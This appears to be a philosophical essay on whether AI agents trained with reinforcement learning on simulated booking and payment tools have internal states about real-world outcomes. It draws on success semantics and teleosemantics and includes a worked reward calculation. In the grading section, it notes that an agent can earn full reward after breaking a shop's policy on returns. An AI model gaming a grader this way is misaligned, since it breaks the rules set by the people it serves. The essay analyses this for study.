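# Whether training on simulated tools gives AI agents content about real-world outcomes

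## How agents are trained on simulated tools

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools that let it send email, make payments or book travel. Companies teach agents to do this largely by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The tools used in this training are mostly *mock tools*, which accept the same calls as a real service and return plausible replies but don't send messages or move money. Calls to a *live tool* have real effects, such as charging a card or reserving a hotel room. An agent can therefore complete thousands of hotel bookings in training without reserving a real room, and then start booking for real customers.

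Training on simulated tools raises a question in the philosophy of mind about what the agent's internal states represent. When the finished agent tells a customer that a booking has gone through, the internal state that leads it to say so might be about a hotel room, an entry in a practice database, or neither. What the state is about determines whether the agent is right when the database has an entry but the hotel has no guest. This training also poses a problem for success semantics, the theory that a belief gets its content from the conditions under which actions based on it succeed, because the agent's successes in training were simulated.

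### Content, misrepresentation and grounding

In philosophy, the *content* of an internal state is what the state is about, and it determines when the state is correct. If Ana believes that the corner pharmacy is open, her belief is about the pharmacy, so it is mistaken if the pharmacy is closed, even if the sign on the door reads "open".

The mistaken case is *misrepresentation*, which makes content hard to explain because a theory of content has to allow a state to be wrong about its own subject. If a state were about whatever caused it, Ana's belief would be about the sign that caused it, and she would have made no mistake.

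*Referential grounding* is the connection between a representation and the thing in the world it is about. A traveller's thought of Lisbon is connected to the city through maps, tickets, other people's talk and perhaps a visit. The same six letters printed by a random generator have no such connection. Engineers use "grounded" more loosely. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* (Shi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the word to training environments derived from the code of real tool servers. A travel database can be grounded in this sense even if every reservation in it is fictitious.

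### One training episode

Training setups have the same basic parts across the industry. Barber and Denain, who gathered accounts from 18 people in the business for the research organisation Epoch AI, describe an environment (the actions open to the model, and the files or simulated application that determine their effects), a task (an instruction and a grader) and an update to the model. An invented hotel booking, modelled on two published systems, shows how these parts fit together. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a test for customer-service agents. Its airline half contains 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, all synthetic. *MUA-RL* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used *τ-bench*'s tasks for training.

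A second language model plays the customer and asks for a room for two nights at $240 in total. The agent searches a table of rooms, checks the price with the customer and calls a booking tool with the guest's name, the dates and a payment method. The tool is a short program that looks up the payment method in the guest's profile, writes a row in the bookings table and returns "confirmed". The agent tells the customer that the booking went through, and the episode ends.

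The grader then compares the final database with a target that the task's author prepared. In Yao and colleagues' design, the reward is 1 if the two are identical and the agent's messages contained the required information, and 0 otherwise. *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for evaluating agents that draws on the same tasks, gives a price or a confirmation as examples of that information. Zhao and colleagues dropped the message requirement because they found that it interfered with learning to use the tools, so their grader checks only the database. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that even under their stricter grader, an agent can earn the full reward after breaking the shop's policy by returning goods without the customer's explicit consent.

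The last step changes the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input. Zhao and colleagues use Group Relative Policy Optimization, a method that compares several attempts at the same task. Each attempt gets an *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

They run eight attempts per task. Suppose three leave the right row in the table. Of the other five, one books three nights, one calls the tool twice and leaves two rows, and three give up early. The mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375, so each success has an advantage of 1 − 0.375 = +0.625, and each failure has 0 − 0.375 = −0.375. Dividing these by the standard deviation, about 0.48, gives scaled values of roughly +1.29 and −0.77.

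The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the agent's words and tool calls in the three successful attempts more likely, and those in the five failures less likely. It caps the size of each adjustment and applies a small penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. If all eight attempts had the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the comparison would provide no training signal. This is why several of Barber and Denain's interviewees want tasks that the model solves at least 2 or 3 per cent of the time.

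Zhao and colleagues leave the tool's replies and the customer's messages out of the quantity they optimise. The update therefore trains what the agent does before and after reading the word "confirmed", without training the model to produce that word.

No term in this calculation refers to a hotel. The rewards come from comparing two tables, the probabilities come from the model, and the rest are constants. If every hotel in the city closed between the third and fourth attempts, all eight rewards would stay the same, whereas deleting the row would change a 1 to a 0. Real hotels have no influence through the reward, but they may have some through the reference copy, which has already learned from a great deal of human writing about hotels, and through the target, which was written by someone with hotels in mind.

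### What the agent's "booked" state could be about

Suppose that in successful episodes, reading "confirmed" puts the agent into a single internal state, *state B*, which makes it stop calling tools and report the booking. This is a simplification, since several overlapping patterns of activity may produce this behaviour in an actual network. The scores in a training paper are evidence about behaviour, but they provide little evidence about which patterns produce it.

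State B has at least four candidate contents. It could be about the confirmation message, about the row in the training table, about a room that a real hotel is holding, or about a booking in whatever system the tool happens to address. The candidates differ over when the state is correct:

| Candidate content | Mock tool: "confirmed", row present | Mock tool: "confirmed", but a bug blocks the row | Live tool: "confirmed", hotel holds the room | Live tool: "confirmed", but the hotel has no record |
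|---|---|---|---|---|
| The confirmation message | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| A row in the training table | correct | mistaken | mistaken | mistaken |
| A room that a real hotel holds | mistaken | mistaken | correct | mistaken |
| A booking in whatever system the tool addresses | correct | mistaken | correct | mistaken |

Each reading of state B has an awkward consequence. On the real-room reading, state B was mistaken in every episode that earned a reward, so training reinforced only errors. On the row reading, the deployed agent would be wrong every time it successfully booked a room. If state B is only about the message, it is always correct, even when the customer arrives at a hotel that has no record of her, and that seems to make correctness too easy to achieve.

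The "whatever system" reading gives the verdicts most people would probably want by assuming that a row in a test database and a hotel's commitment to a guest are bookings in the same sense. Perhaps they are, and the row is a booking at a fictional hotel. Or perhaps the row is a booking only in the way that Monopoly money is money. State B may also have no definite content, and merely link reading a certain string to stopping.

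Ordinary training episodes do not settle whether agents acquire content about real-world outcomes. When the mock tool works, the message, the database row and the booking in the system the agent called all occur together, so the reward is 1 whichever of them the agent is described as getting right.

### Why developers avoid live services

Agents could be trained on real bookings instead, but this would be expensive. Zhao and colleagues trained each model on 165 tasks, with eight attempts per task, over 25 passes through the data, or about 33,000 episodes. If three in eight of those episodes had reserved a real room at $240, the bookings for each model would have cost close to $3 million, and hotels would have held about 12,000 rooms that no one would use.

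Cost is only one reason to simulate tools. Pandya, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Echoverse*, a technical report from Microsoft Research, point out that the applications that matter most sit behind a login and keep a lasting state, so synthetic versions have to stand in for them. Microsoft's web article on the project, *Echoverse*, explains that with the real applications, every attempt would write to a real account, nobody could reset the account between tries, and the true state would stay hidden behind the screen. The calculation above needs a reset because it compares eight attempts from the same starting point. If a real hotel had one room left, the first attempt would book it and the other seven would fail regardless of what the agent did.

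Public websites need no login, but their owners redesign pages, dates advance and hosts block automated traffic. Even services that only return information can be hard to use at scale. *SynthTools* (Castellani, Ye and colleagues, 2025) lists obstacles such as access keys, usage quotas, rate limits and interfaces that change or disappear.

Companies build copies of real websites and applications to train agents. TechRepublic's *Tech Giants Build Fake Amazon and Gmail to Train AI Agents* (2025) reported that Amazon, Google and Microsoft were making replicas of popular web platforms. Barber and Denain cite a price of about $20,000 for a website replica, and one of their interviewees put a good copy of a complex product such as Slack, the workplace chat service, at around $300,000. Developers usually run the copies in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions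 from affecting anything outside it. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv*, for instance, packages such environments as containers, which are self-contained bundles of software that run the same way on any machine.

### How developers build the stand-ins

The most direct method is to write an application with its own database. AppWorld, a well-known example, has nine apps with 457 functions between them, and according to *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) its tests look for unintended changes as well as for completion of the task. Microsoft's twelve training worlds include stand-ins for mail, banking, health records and holiday rentals. The grader there takes the difference between the database before and after the episode, so an agent that claims to have closed a support ticket fails unless the ticket's row has changed. (Microsoft's own experiments used this grader to select successful runs by a stronger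 model, which the smaller model then learned to imitate. That is supervised training, but the question about content arises in the same way.)

Another approach is to record a real service's replies and replay them during training. In *Training LLMs for Multi-Step Tool Orchestration with Constrained Data Synthesis*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran sequences of calls against the live services of Booking.com, the travel company, and stored more than 100,000 replies from 40 functions. They recorded sequences because later calls depend on earlier replies. For example, a request for room details needs the hotel's ID number from an earlier search. During training, a recorded call always returns the same stored reply, and a call that is not in the store returns an error such as "No results found". The reward depends on whether the agent's calls run and match a reference sequence in the right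 order, not on a database.

Castellani and colleagues use a language model to simulate the tools. The model receives a description of the tool and the current situation, checks the call and writes what a real service might return. This method scales very well (they released 73,883 tools in 6,800 environments), but the replies are occasionally inconsistent. To measure accuracy, they compared 161 of the simulator's replies with those of ACEBench, a test suite whose tools run as ordinary code, and 151 matched. In one matching pair, about a flight change, the simulator's reply stated that a price difference of 1,800 yuan "has been charged", and ACEBench's output also listed the sum as paid. No money left any account in either case, so the reply was accurate in the sense that it agreed with another simulation.

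In *Synthesize and Reward*, Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026) run each environment as a separate server process, reached through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting language models to tools. Their 20 servers provide 343 tools, including ones for email, payments, and booking flights and hotels. Each attempt gets a private copy of the state, so one attempt's bookings cannot affect another's. The servers can produce failures that a recording would miss, such as a transfer that is rejected because an earlier one emptied the account.

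Abdelaziz and colleagues call these environments "live", meaning that a program is running and its state changes as the agent acts. The "real entities" in their training queries are entries in the servers' own data, and their payment and booking tools are mock tools in the terms used here. Cheng and colleagues use "live" for the actual Booking.com service, but their agent trains on the recording. Microsoft uses the word both for public websites and for the database inside its own synthetic world, and Zhao and colleagues describe the database behind their fictional shop and airline as "real" and "operational". These words don't mislead engineers, who use them to distinguish a working system from a canned answer. However, a paper can describe training agents in live environments even if none of their actions had an effect outside those environments.

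### Tools that read and tools that write

How much a simulation leaves out depends on what the tool does. Shi and colleagues sort tools into those that *read* (look up the weather, search for flights), those that *write* (create a record, delete a file) and those that *process* (resize an image, compute a sum). There is almost no difference between mock and real tools in the last group, because a sum computed in a sandbox is the same as one computed outside it.

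Read tools can carry real facts into training. When Cheng and colleagues recorded the price of a rental car, the reply depended on an actual company's offer, so an agent that trains on the reply has a causal link to that offer through the recording. But recorded prices go out of date. The "No results found" error is a worse problem, because an agent that makes a reasonable query about a hotel outside the store gets this reply even though Booking.com might have offered rooms there. Still, such replies are true or false of something beyond the training system.

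A mock write, such as a simulated hotel booking, differs in kind from a mock read. When the tool returns "confirmed", the program has only added a row to its own data, and no hotel holds a matching reservation. Recording real replies does not solve this problem. The worked examples of Cheng and colleagues are searches and price checks, but replaying a stored reply to a real booking would only return an old confirmation number, without reserving anything new.

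A single episode can involve both kinds of tool. Microsoft filled its holiday-rental world with listings, hosts and reviews from Inside Airbnb, a public dataset about actual properties. An agent there can read the real amenities of an existing flat and then "book" it, but no reservation is made with the host. The state that the agent forms about the flat is plausibly connected to a real building, even though the booking is fictional. So one internal state could be partly grounded, and a theory of content for state B has to account for the fictional booking as well as the real flat.

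Training data is also scarcest for write tools. Shi and colleagues analysed three large public datasets for training tool use and found that read tools made up over 75 per cent of the tools, and in some cases more than 90. Real write tools tend to require registration, authentication and deployment, so simple lookups are easier to obtain. To address this, they had a language model turn the code of more than 1,000 real servers into programs that run offline. The resulting write tools are all mocks, but there are many more of them, and they have realistic rules and error conditions.

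### Frozen weights

After training, a developer typically *freezes* the model's weights, which means they no longer change while the model is in use. Microsoft, for example, ran the model it had trained on synthetic applications "unchanged" on public websites, where it did somewhat better than the version from before that training.

An agent with frozen weights can still react to an error message, try another date or apologise for a mistake, because the model's internal activity varies with each new piece of text. But these experiences don't change its weights. Suppose the agent from the example now makes its first live booking. The booking charges $240 to a real card, a real hotel holds a room, the tool returns "confirmed", and the agent enters state B exactly as it learned to do in the sandbox. Whether the stay goes well or the guest finds the hotel full, the weights that produce state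 B stay the same unless the developer collects records of such bookings and trains the model again.

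## How success semantics derives content from action and reinforcement

Both in the sandbox and with a live service, state B causes the agent to stop calling tools and tell the customer that the booking has gone through. Success semantics starts with that behaviour and the conditions under which it works, whereas a causal theory of content would look for a difference in what produces the state.

### Ramsey's chicken

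Success semantics grew out of one paragraph by the philosopher Frank Ramsey in Ramsey and Moore's *Facts and Propositions* (1927), a symposium on the analysis of belief. Ramsey described a chicken that avoids a certain sort of caterpillar after unpleasant experiences with it. He was willing to call this a belief that such caterpillars are poisonous, although the chicken has no word for poison. He suggested that its behaviour is tied to poison because its actions are useful "if, and only if, the caterpillars were actually poisonous". Avoiding harmless caterpillars would needlessly deprive it of food.

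The chicken can therefore be wrong, which a theory of content has to allow. The caterpillar's markings trigger the avoidance, and a harmless caterpillar with the same markings would trigger it too. But avoidance is useful because of the poison, so the belief is about poison and is false of the harmless caterpillar. Similarly, the sign on the door causes Ana's belief about the pharmacy, but her walk to the corner succeeds only if the pharmacy is open.

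Ramsey thought an exact analysis of the chicken example would be very difficult, and he set this kind of belief aside to discuss beliefs that people express in words. An agent that tells a customer about her booking also uses words, so it isn't obvious that the chicken is the right model for state B.

### Whyte's principles and the circle between them

The philosopher Jamie Whyte dropped Ramsey's restriction. In a 1990 paper called *Success Semantics*, he proposed that every belief gets its content from the success of actions. In plain words:

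*Belief principle:* a belief's content is the condition that would guarantee that the actions it causes fulfil the desires behind them.

*Ramsey's Principle Re-Situated* (Dokic and Engel 2004) calls this Ramsey's principle and stresses that the condition must stay the same whatever the agent wants. Ana's belief leads her to go to the corner if she wants aspirin, and to send a stranger there if he has cut his hand and she wants to help him. The outcomes differ, but both actions succeed if the pharmacy is open, so that is what her belief is about.

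This explains the content of beliefs through the fulfilment of desires, and a desire has content too, since it is a desire *for* something. Whyte's account of desires mirrors his account of beliefs:

*Desire principle:* a desire's content is the outcome that the actions it causes would bring about if the beliefs behind them were true.

Each principle is plausible, but together they are circular. We can't work out what Ana's belief is about without knowing what would fulfil her desire, and we can't work that out without knowing what would make her belief true. Papineau (1993), in *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, compares this to solving a single equation with two unknowns. The principles limit which contents can go together, but they don't fix any of them.

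The booking agent shows how much they leave open. Suppose the customer's request puts the agent into a state that keeps it searching, checking prices and calling the booking tool until something ends the state. Call it *state D*, since it plays the part of a desire. (Whether a real network has one such state is as uncertain as it was for state B.) Now take two descriptions of the agent:

- State D is a desire that a hotel hold a room, and state B is a belief that a hotel is holding one.
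- State D is a desire for a row in the bookings table, and state B is a belief that the row is there.

Both descriptions satisfy both principles, because in each case, if state B is correct when the agent stops, stopping leaves the world as state D requires. The principles do rule out a mixed description, in which the agent wants a room but believes there is a row, because in the sandbox the row could exist without fulfilling the desire. But they don't determine whether both states are about rooms or both are about rows, which is the question that matters here.

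### Breaking the circle with reinforcement

Whyte tried to avoid this circularity in a second paper, *The Normal Rewards of Success* (1991). If some desires, which he called *basic desires*, have contents that don't depend on any belief, the two principles can derive the other contents from them. A basic desire is for whatever *reinforcingly satisfies* it, meaning the outcome that ends the desire in a way that makes the agent more likely to repeat what led to it.

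Whyte gave no formal version. Chandler (2006), in *Whyte on desire fulfilment conditions*, reconstructs one. An outcome G is what a desire D is for if and only if:

1. D makes the agent perform some action A, which brings about G, and G puts an end to D; and
2. the ending of D raises the probability that D will cause A in the future.

Someone who wants chocolate goes to the fridge and gets some. The chocolate ends the craving and makes her more likely to go to the fridge the next time she has one. Success semantics requires this reinforcement because desires can also end for the wrong reasons. Chandler points out that a glass of sour milk may end someone's hunger but doesn't encourage them to drink sour milk the next time they are hungry.

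In three of the eight attempts in the worked training example, the agent gave up early. Giving up ended state D, but those attempts had an advantage of about −0.77, so the update made giving up less likely. Giving up therefore fails the test, as sour milk does. The message "confirmed" also fails, because if a bug prevents the row from being written, the message still ends state D but the grader gives 0. The row passes because writing it leads the tool to return "confirmed", which ends state D, and leads the grader to give 1. A room at a real hotel played no part in either effect.

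On this account, state D is a desire for the row, or strictly for a table that matches the one the task's author prepared. The belief principle implies that state B is about the row, because state B causes the agent to stop and report, and stopping fulfils state D only if the row is there. State B is therefore mistaken when a bug has blocked the row, even though the agent has read "confirmed". This is a better result than the message reading gives, because on that reading state B could never be wrong.

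The desire that success semantics assigns to the agent depends on whether one holds fixed which database the grader checks. If the tool had written to a second database while the grader still checked the first, the reward would have been 0, which suggests a desire about one particular table. If the grader checked whichever database the tool had written to, the desire would look more like one for a booking in whatever system the tool writes to. Ordinary episodes never distinguish these desires, because the tool writes to the same database that the grader checks.

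### How far a reward resembles satisfaction

This assumes that a training reward affects state D as chocolate affects a craving. The comparison is fairly secure on reinforcement, because the training update makes the words and tool calls of a successful attempt more likely, which is close to Chandler's second condition.

The case for the satisfying half is weaker. In Chandler's formula, the end of the desire causes the reinforcement. In the training run, state D ends when the agent reads "confirmed", but this changes no weights. The update comes later, and the model never sees its score during the episode. The row causes both the agent's stopping and the update, but neither of these causes the other. Whyte's looser wording, that the outcome ends the desire *in a way that* reinforces, may cover this arrangement. But it was written for animals, in which relief and learning are parts of one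 process, and it leaves unclear how it applies to a system in which they happen in different programs.

Rewards also depend on the rest of the group. When three of eight attempts succeeded, each success had a scaled advantage of about +1.29. If seven had succeeded, the figure would be (1 − 0.875) ÷ 0.33, or about +0.38, and if all eight had, it would be zero. Applied to single episodes, the theory would imply that a row fulfils state D while the agent is unreliable and stops fulfilling it once the agent never fails, which is absurd. A defender can answer that the theory should consider the effect a row tends to have when the agent could fail. That seems reasonable, but it already moves the account away from what happened in a given episode.

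Papineau doubts that reinforcement can explain the content of desires even in people. He has often satisfied his desire for chocolate by going to the corner shop, but he hasn't come to want to visit the shop for its own sake. People don't need conditioning to go there, because they can work out that the shop is a means to chocolate. He regards reinforcement as a more primitive alternative to such reasoning, in which an animal comes to desire a means because it has worked before. Applied to the agent, this would suggest that training has instilled an urge to call the booking tool for its own sake.

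This objection is weaker against applying the theory to the agent than against the theory in general, because updates like these strongly shaped the agent's behaviour but explain only some of what people do. Still, it shows that a rise in the probability of an action is poor evidence that the action has a goal. The comparison supports the claim that if state D is a basic desire in Whyte's sense, a mock booking fulfils it, but it doesn't establish that the agent has desires.

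### Imitation cherries and mock bookings

Whyte saw that reinforcement can favour the wrong outcome. Suppose a shopper wants genuine cherries, perhaps for her health, but can't tell them from a good imitation. She eats the imitation, her desire goes away, and she becomes more likely to return to the same stall. The imitation reinforcingly satisfies her desire, although she hasn't had what she wanted.

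Conversely, a desire can come true without going away. She wants to have some cherries, and somebody slips a bag of them into her handbag without her noticing. Her desire has come true, but it persists and she learns nothing. An agent would be in a similar position if the booking tool wrote the row and then returned a time-out error. The row would exist, but state D would continue, and the agent might call the tool again and lower its score by adding a second row.

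To fix this, Whyte asked what would reinforcingly satisfy the desire under normal conditions. He couldn't define normal conditions as those in which reinforcement and fulfilment coincide, because fulfilment is what he was trying to explain. He also couldn't define them as the usual conditions, because people can be wrong most of the time. In the sandbox, for example, every booking is a mock, so this definition would count mock bookings as normal. He instead proposed that an outcome fulfils a basic desire only if it would keep reinforcingly satisfying that desire however much the agent's perception improved.

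This correctly implies that the shopper desires genuine cherries. If her palate improved until she could taste the difference, the imitation would disappoint her and she would stop going back to the stall, but genuine cherries would still satisfy her.

Suppose the booking agent could always tell a mock tool from a live one. The grader would still compare the same two tables, find the row and give a reward of 1, and the update would still make the successful calls more likely. The shopper's own response to the fruit does the reinforcing, so a change in what she can perceive changes what gets reinforced, but the agent's perception has no such connection to its reward. By Whyte's test, the mock booking therefore counts as the thing state D is for, because, unlike the imitation cherries, it keeps its power to reinforce.

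One could object that the test also requires state D to end, and that an agent that recognised the mock might keep looking for a real hotel after seeing "confirmed". But such an agent would either run out of turns or make extra calls that altered the table, so it would lose reward until further updates taught it to settle for mocks. The verdict would then stand, but an agent that has learned to settle for mocks may no longer have the desire we set out to interpret.

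Improving the grader in the test would not settle whether the agent's task was to reserve a room or to produce the right row. The grader determines what gets reinforced, so it may seem to be the perceiver that the test should improve. But a grader that could check the hotel's own records would give 0 to every episode in the sandbox, and the agent would learn nothing. Whether that grader is improved or broken depends on which task the agent had.

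### Which improvements count

The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi made a general version of this complaint in 2007. She argued that we can't decide what counts as an improvement in someone's perception without assuming something about what that person wants. Whyte's test would then presuppose the contents it is meant to explain.

Whyte could reply by defining an improvement as any increase in the ability to tell states of the world apart, without mentioning desires, but this definition is too broad. It includes the ability to distinguish one subatomic particle from another, and what the shopper would enjoy if she could do that has no bearing on her present taste for cherries. The relevant abilities are those that distinguish cherries from imitations, and we select them because we already know that she wants cherries.

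Improved perception can also change what someone wants. A shopper who developed a finer palate might be satisfied only by cherries of a certain acidity, and Whyte's test would then imply that she had never really wanted ordinary cherries. The agent that learns to settle for mocks raises the same difficulty, because in both cases the imagined change alters the desire we are trying to measure.

The booking agent could be improved in many ways. It might detect how quickly the server replies, whether the guest's name comes from a list of invented names, or whether any building stands at the hotel's address. The last seems more important than the first only if we assume that the booking is for a place to sleep, and that assumption makes the test circular. Still, the circularity does little to weaken the verdict on mock bookings, because the grader ignores all these differences and would reward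 a mock booking whichever of them the agent could detect. Hattiangadi's objection makes Whyte's test a poor foundation for a theory of content, but it doesn't support the view that the agent has content about real rooms.

### From basic desires to desires about the future

Some desires can't be basic. Chandler gives Whyte's examples of wanting to be cremated and wanting one's distant descendants to prosper. The person who has these desires is dead by the time they come true, so their fulfilment can't satisfy or reinforce anything.

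The same would be true of a desire that a guest sleep in the room she has booked. The episode ends when the agent reports the booking, and the stay would take place days or weeks later. Even if training used real hotels, a grader that ran at the end of the episode could reward the reservation but not the stay. So if success semantics gives an agent content about such outcomes, it must do so through the agent's beliefs.

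Whyte derives the contents of desires and beliefs in three steps. He first uses reinforcement to determine the contents of the basic desires. He then applies the belief principle to work out the contents of the beliefs that combine with those desires to cause action. Finally, he uses those beliefs and the desire principle to work out the contents of the remaining desires.

Chandler argues that the second step can never lead to the third. Suppose we know only what state D is for, and we want the content of state B. If state B causes actions only together with state D, we can work out its content, but there is no further desire to interpret in the third step. If state B also combines with a wish that the guest sleep well, causing the agent to send her directions to the hotel, we can't complete the second step, because the belief principle covers *every* desire with which the belief would cause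 an action. We would already have to know what the wish is for, which is what we were supposed to learn in the third step.

Because several beliefs usually lie behind one action, Papineau proposes to fix all their truth conditions at once, like the unknowns in a set of simultaneous equations. Desires could be treated the same way, with the basic ones as known values. This would avoid Chandler's problem about the order of the steps, but it does not guarantee a single solution. Papineau points out that if one assignment of contents fits the principle that true beliefs lead to satisfied desires, another that swaps what the concepts refer to in the same way throughout will fit equally well. Reinforcement rules out such swaps only for the basic desires. If an agent's only known value is a row in a table, a solution about fictional guests in a fictional hotel might fit as well as one about real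 people.

Chandler also objects that if an agent's beliefs are true, its action will guarantee many outcomes it doesn't care about, and the desire principle gives no reason to exclude these from what the agent wanted. For example, a successful live booking also charges a card and leaves one fewer room for other travellers.

### Starting from the agent's own states

A 2024 revision of the theory still bases content on reinforcement but replaces Whyte's basic desires with simpler motives, such as hunger, thirst, an itch, or a liking for a certain taste. On this view, wanting to eat genuine cherries is not basic, because whether the desire goes away depends on whether the shopper believes the cherries are genuine. The simpler motives, called *sensory inclinations*, are directed at the agent's own internal states. An inclination toward a cherry-like taste is directed at the experience of that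 taste, which itself ends the inclination and reinforces whatever led to it. A vole or an infant can have such an inclination without any belief about what it is tasting.

The imitation cherries are then no longer a counterexample, because they produce the taste and so fulfil the inclination. An adult might even notice that imitations satisfy her just as well, and so discover that her supposed desire for genuine cherries was only a liking for the taste. We don't need to imagine better perception, so Hattiangadi's objection does not apply.

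Content about the outside world comes in at the next level. The simplest representations act together with these inclinations, and they are about whatever in the world would make the resulting behaviour fulfil them. The eater might represent that the small red object in front of her will taste like a cherry, and if it is a painted stone she is wrong. These representations help to fix the contents of further motives, which help to fix further representations, and so on upwards. The lower levels carry few commitments about what things really are. To represent the difference between two things that always produce the same experience, an agent has to climb high enough to have representations about the *causes* of its experiences. (A brain in a vat would be in that position too, with a program in place of the fruit.)

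It's hard to find the bottom level in a booking agent. The best candidate for an internal state that ends state D is the activity that follows the word "confirmed". But that activity isn't what reinforces behavior, since if a bug blocks the row, the activity still occurs and the attempt scores 0. The reward does the reinforcing, and the grader computes it outside the model. One could count the model, the grader and the update algorithm as a single learning system, so that a reward of 1 becomes one of its internal states. The system's basic inclination would then be toward that reward, and state B, which leads to stopping, would be about whatever makes stopping earn the reward, which is again the right row.

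The revision still shows what an agent would need in order to have more than this. The agent would have to represent that something produces the replies it receives, and that a hotel and a practice database can produce the same reply. Training on *τ-bench*-style tasks does not reward an agent for drawing that distinction, but a language model may have learned it from text before this training.

### Obstacles the agent doesn't represent

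The belief principle identifies a belief's content with what would guarantee success. Robert Brandom objected in 1994 that true beliefs never guarantee success, because an action can fail through ignorance as well as error. You may be right about everything you have considered and still fail to lift your glass because someone has glued it to the table.

Agents trained on mock tools are especially vulnerable to this problem. Suppose a real hotel accepts a reservation when it is already overbooked. Everything the agent represents about the booking could be correct, and the guest would still have no bed. If the content of state B has to guarantee the guest a bed, it must include the conditions that the hotel isn't overbooked, that no pipe bursts above the room, and so on indefinitely. It is hard to see how an agent could have acquired such content from a simulation that contained neither overbooking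 nor pipes.

Whyte's answer was that anyone who acts also believes that nothing stands in the way. Nanay (2012), in *Success semantics*, argues that this fails on either reading of the extra belief. If it is whatever belief an agent needs to be motivated, the agent needs only to believe that the action might succeed, and that belief can be true even when the action fails. If it is defined as whatever must be added to the agent's other beliefs to guarantee success, then true beliefs guarantee success by definition, and the theory is empty. Nanay also notes that failing to believe in an obstacle isn't the same as believing that there is none. For example, an agent that has never come across overbooking has no state about it. An agent trained on the simulated servers of Abdelaziz and colleagues has at least had a chance to learn that a transfer can be rejected.

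Dokic and Engel try to keep the guarantee by treating most of the required beliefs as implicit, meaning that the experience of acting would justify them if the agent formed them. In *Still Unsuccessful*, González de Prado Salas (2018) replies that only successful action could justify them. A defender of the principle needs a false belief to explain why an action failed, but when a guest is turned away from a full hotel, the agent gains no justification for believing that the hotel had space.

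Nanay's version of the theory is much narrower and doesn't guarantee success. It covers only *pragmatic representations*, the ones that immediately guide an action. When a person reaches for an apple, for example, they represent where it is, how big it is and how much it weighs. If these representations are correct, she is more likely to succeed, whatever else she is wrong about. González de Prado Salas thinks that unnoticed obstacles undermine even this version. Even if it survives that objection, it has an odd consequence for agents, which Nanay's own example illustrates.

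In Nanay's example, Judy wants to slap Archibald Leach, who is also the film star Cary Grant. She would make the same movement whichever name she knew him by, so Nanay concludes that the same representation guides her hand. That representation covers the position of his face and its distance from her hand, while her beliefs and intentions represent who he is. The parallel with AI agents is imperfect, because Leach and Grant are one man, whereas a mock tool and a live tool are two systems. But Nanay's argument depends on the movement being the same, and an agent can send an identical booking call to a practice server or to a hotel.

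On that reasoning, the state that guides the call is about the guest's name, the dates and the payment method that the call has to contain, not about which system will receive them. Whether the agent takes itself to be reserving a real room would depend on its other states, which Nanay's theory doesn't cover. State B is probably one of these, since it guides a report to the customer more than a call. The restriction that protects the theory from Brandom's objection thus leaves it unable to answer the question about bookings, and brings success semantics close to Ramsey's original account of the chicken's belief.

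### Past successes or present ones

Ramsey's chicken avoids certain caterpillars because of unpleasant experiences in the past, and avoiding them is useful if they are poisonous. Past experience and present usefulness usually support the same account of what the chicken believes. Suppose, however, that a farmer moves the chicken to a yard where the same caterpillars have lost their poison but live only along an electric fence. Avoiding them is still useful, now because of the fence. If past usefulness determines the content of the chicken's belief, it falsely believes that the caterpillars are poisonous, but if present usefulness does, it has a true belief about the danger of a shock.

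On the *historical* (or etiological) *reading* of success semantics, a state's content depends on what made actions succeed while the state was forming. Papineau takes this view. He holds that a thing has a purpose when it exists because some process selected earlier things of its kind for what they did. He counts individual learning as such a process, so a state can acquire a selected function without any genes for it. On the *dispositional reading*, content depends on the conditions under which the actions that the state now tends to cause would succeed. Dokic and Engel lean this way. They allow that history may explain how an organism came to have beliefs at all, but they regard an action's success conditions as facts about the time of the action.

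State B could be about what made stopping succeed in training, or about what would make stopping succeed now. While the agent is training on mock tools, both readings can point to the same row in the training table. They give different results at its first live booking, when the hotel holds a room but the training table hasn't changed. On the first reading, the agent tells a customer with a valid reservation something false. On the second, the hotel's room may be enough to make the agent right, provided that something still determines what counts as success once the agent's weights are frozen and reward can no longer change them.

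## The historical reading of success semantics

If past successes determine what state B is about, its subject is fixed by the time the developer freezes the agent's weights. The first live booking can show whether state B is right, but it can't change what the state is about. Most philosophers who hold this view borrow biology's detailed account of how a thing's past can give it a purpose.

### Selected functions

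A heart pumps blood and also thumps, but only pumping is its function. The usual explanation is historical. Pumping helped earlier animals survive and reproduce, which is why there are hearts today, while thumping contributed nothing. A thing's *selected function* is the effect that caused selection to keep things of its kind.

A thing can have a selected function it can't perform. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of a damaged pineal gland that can't secrete melatonin but still has the function of doing so. Philosophers hope to explain misrepresentation in a similar way, since a mistaken belief also fails at something it is supposed to do.

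Christopher Boorse imagined a leaking gas hose that poisons everyone who comes close enough to repair it. The leak persists because it poisons people, but poisoning them isn't its function, so a function requires more than an effect that makes something persist. Theorists therefore specify which processes can create functions. Karen Neander's 1991 definition covers only the natural selection of inherited traits, which would exclude language models. Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske, like Papineau, also count learning. Justin Garson has argued that selection only requires some variants to last while others disappear, even if none gets copied. The eight booking attempts in the worked example would qualify on Garson's view, because they differ and the update preserves the behaviour of the three successful ones at the expense of the rest.

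Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, apply this idea to language models. They regard training as artificial selection, in which a configuration of weights gets its function from its role in reducing the *loss*, the number that training is designed to minimize. They look for representations in the model's temporary patterns of activity rather than in the weights. State B is such a pattern, so it could get a function from the weights that produce it. Training can therefore plausibly supply selected functions, but this doesn't settle what state B was selected for.

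### Content from use

Millikan treats every representation as a message from a *producer* to a *consumer*. These may be two animals or two parts of one brain. When a beaver slaps its tail on the water, nearby beavers dive. Diving helps them if there is danger and otherwise wastes energy. The splash therefore means that there is danger at that place and time. More exactly, its content is the condition that must hold for the consumer's response to do its job in the way that explains why such responses survived. This is true even if most splashes are false alarms, because only the times diving helped explain why beavers still do it.

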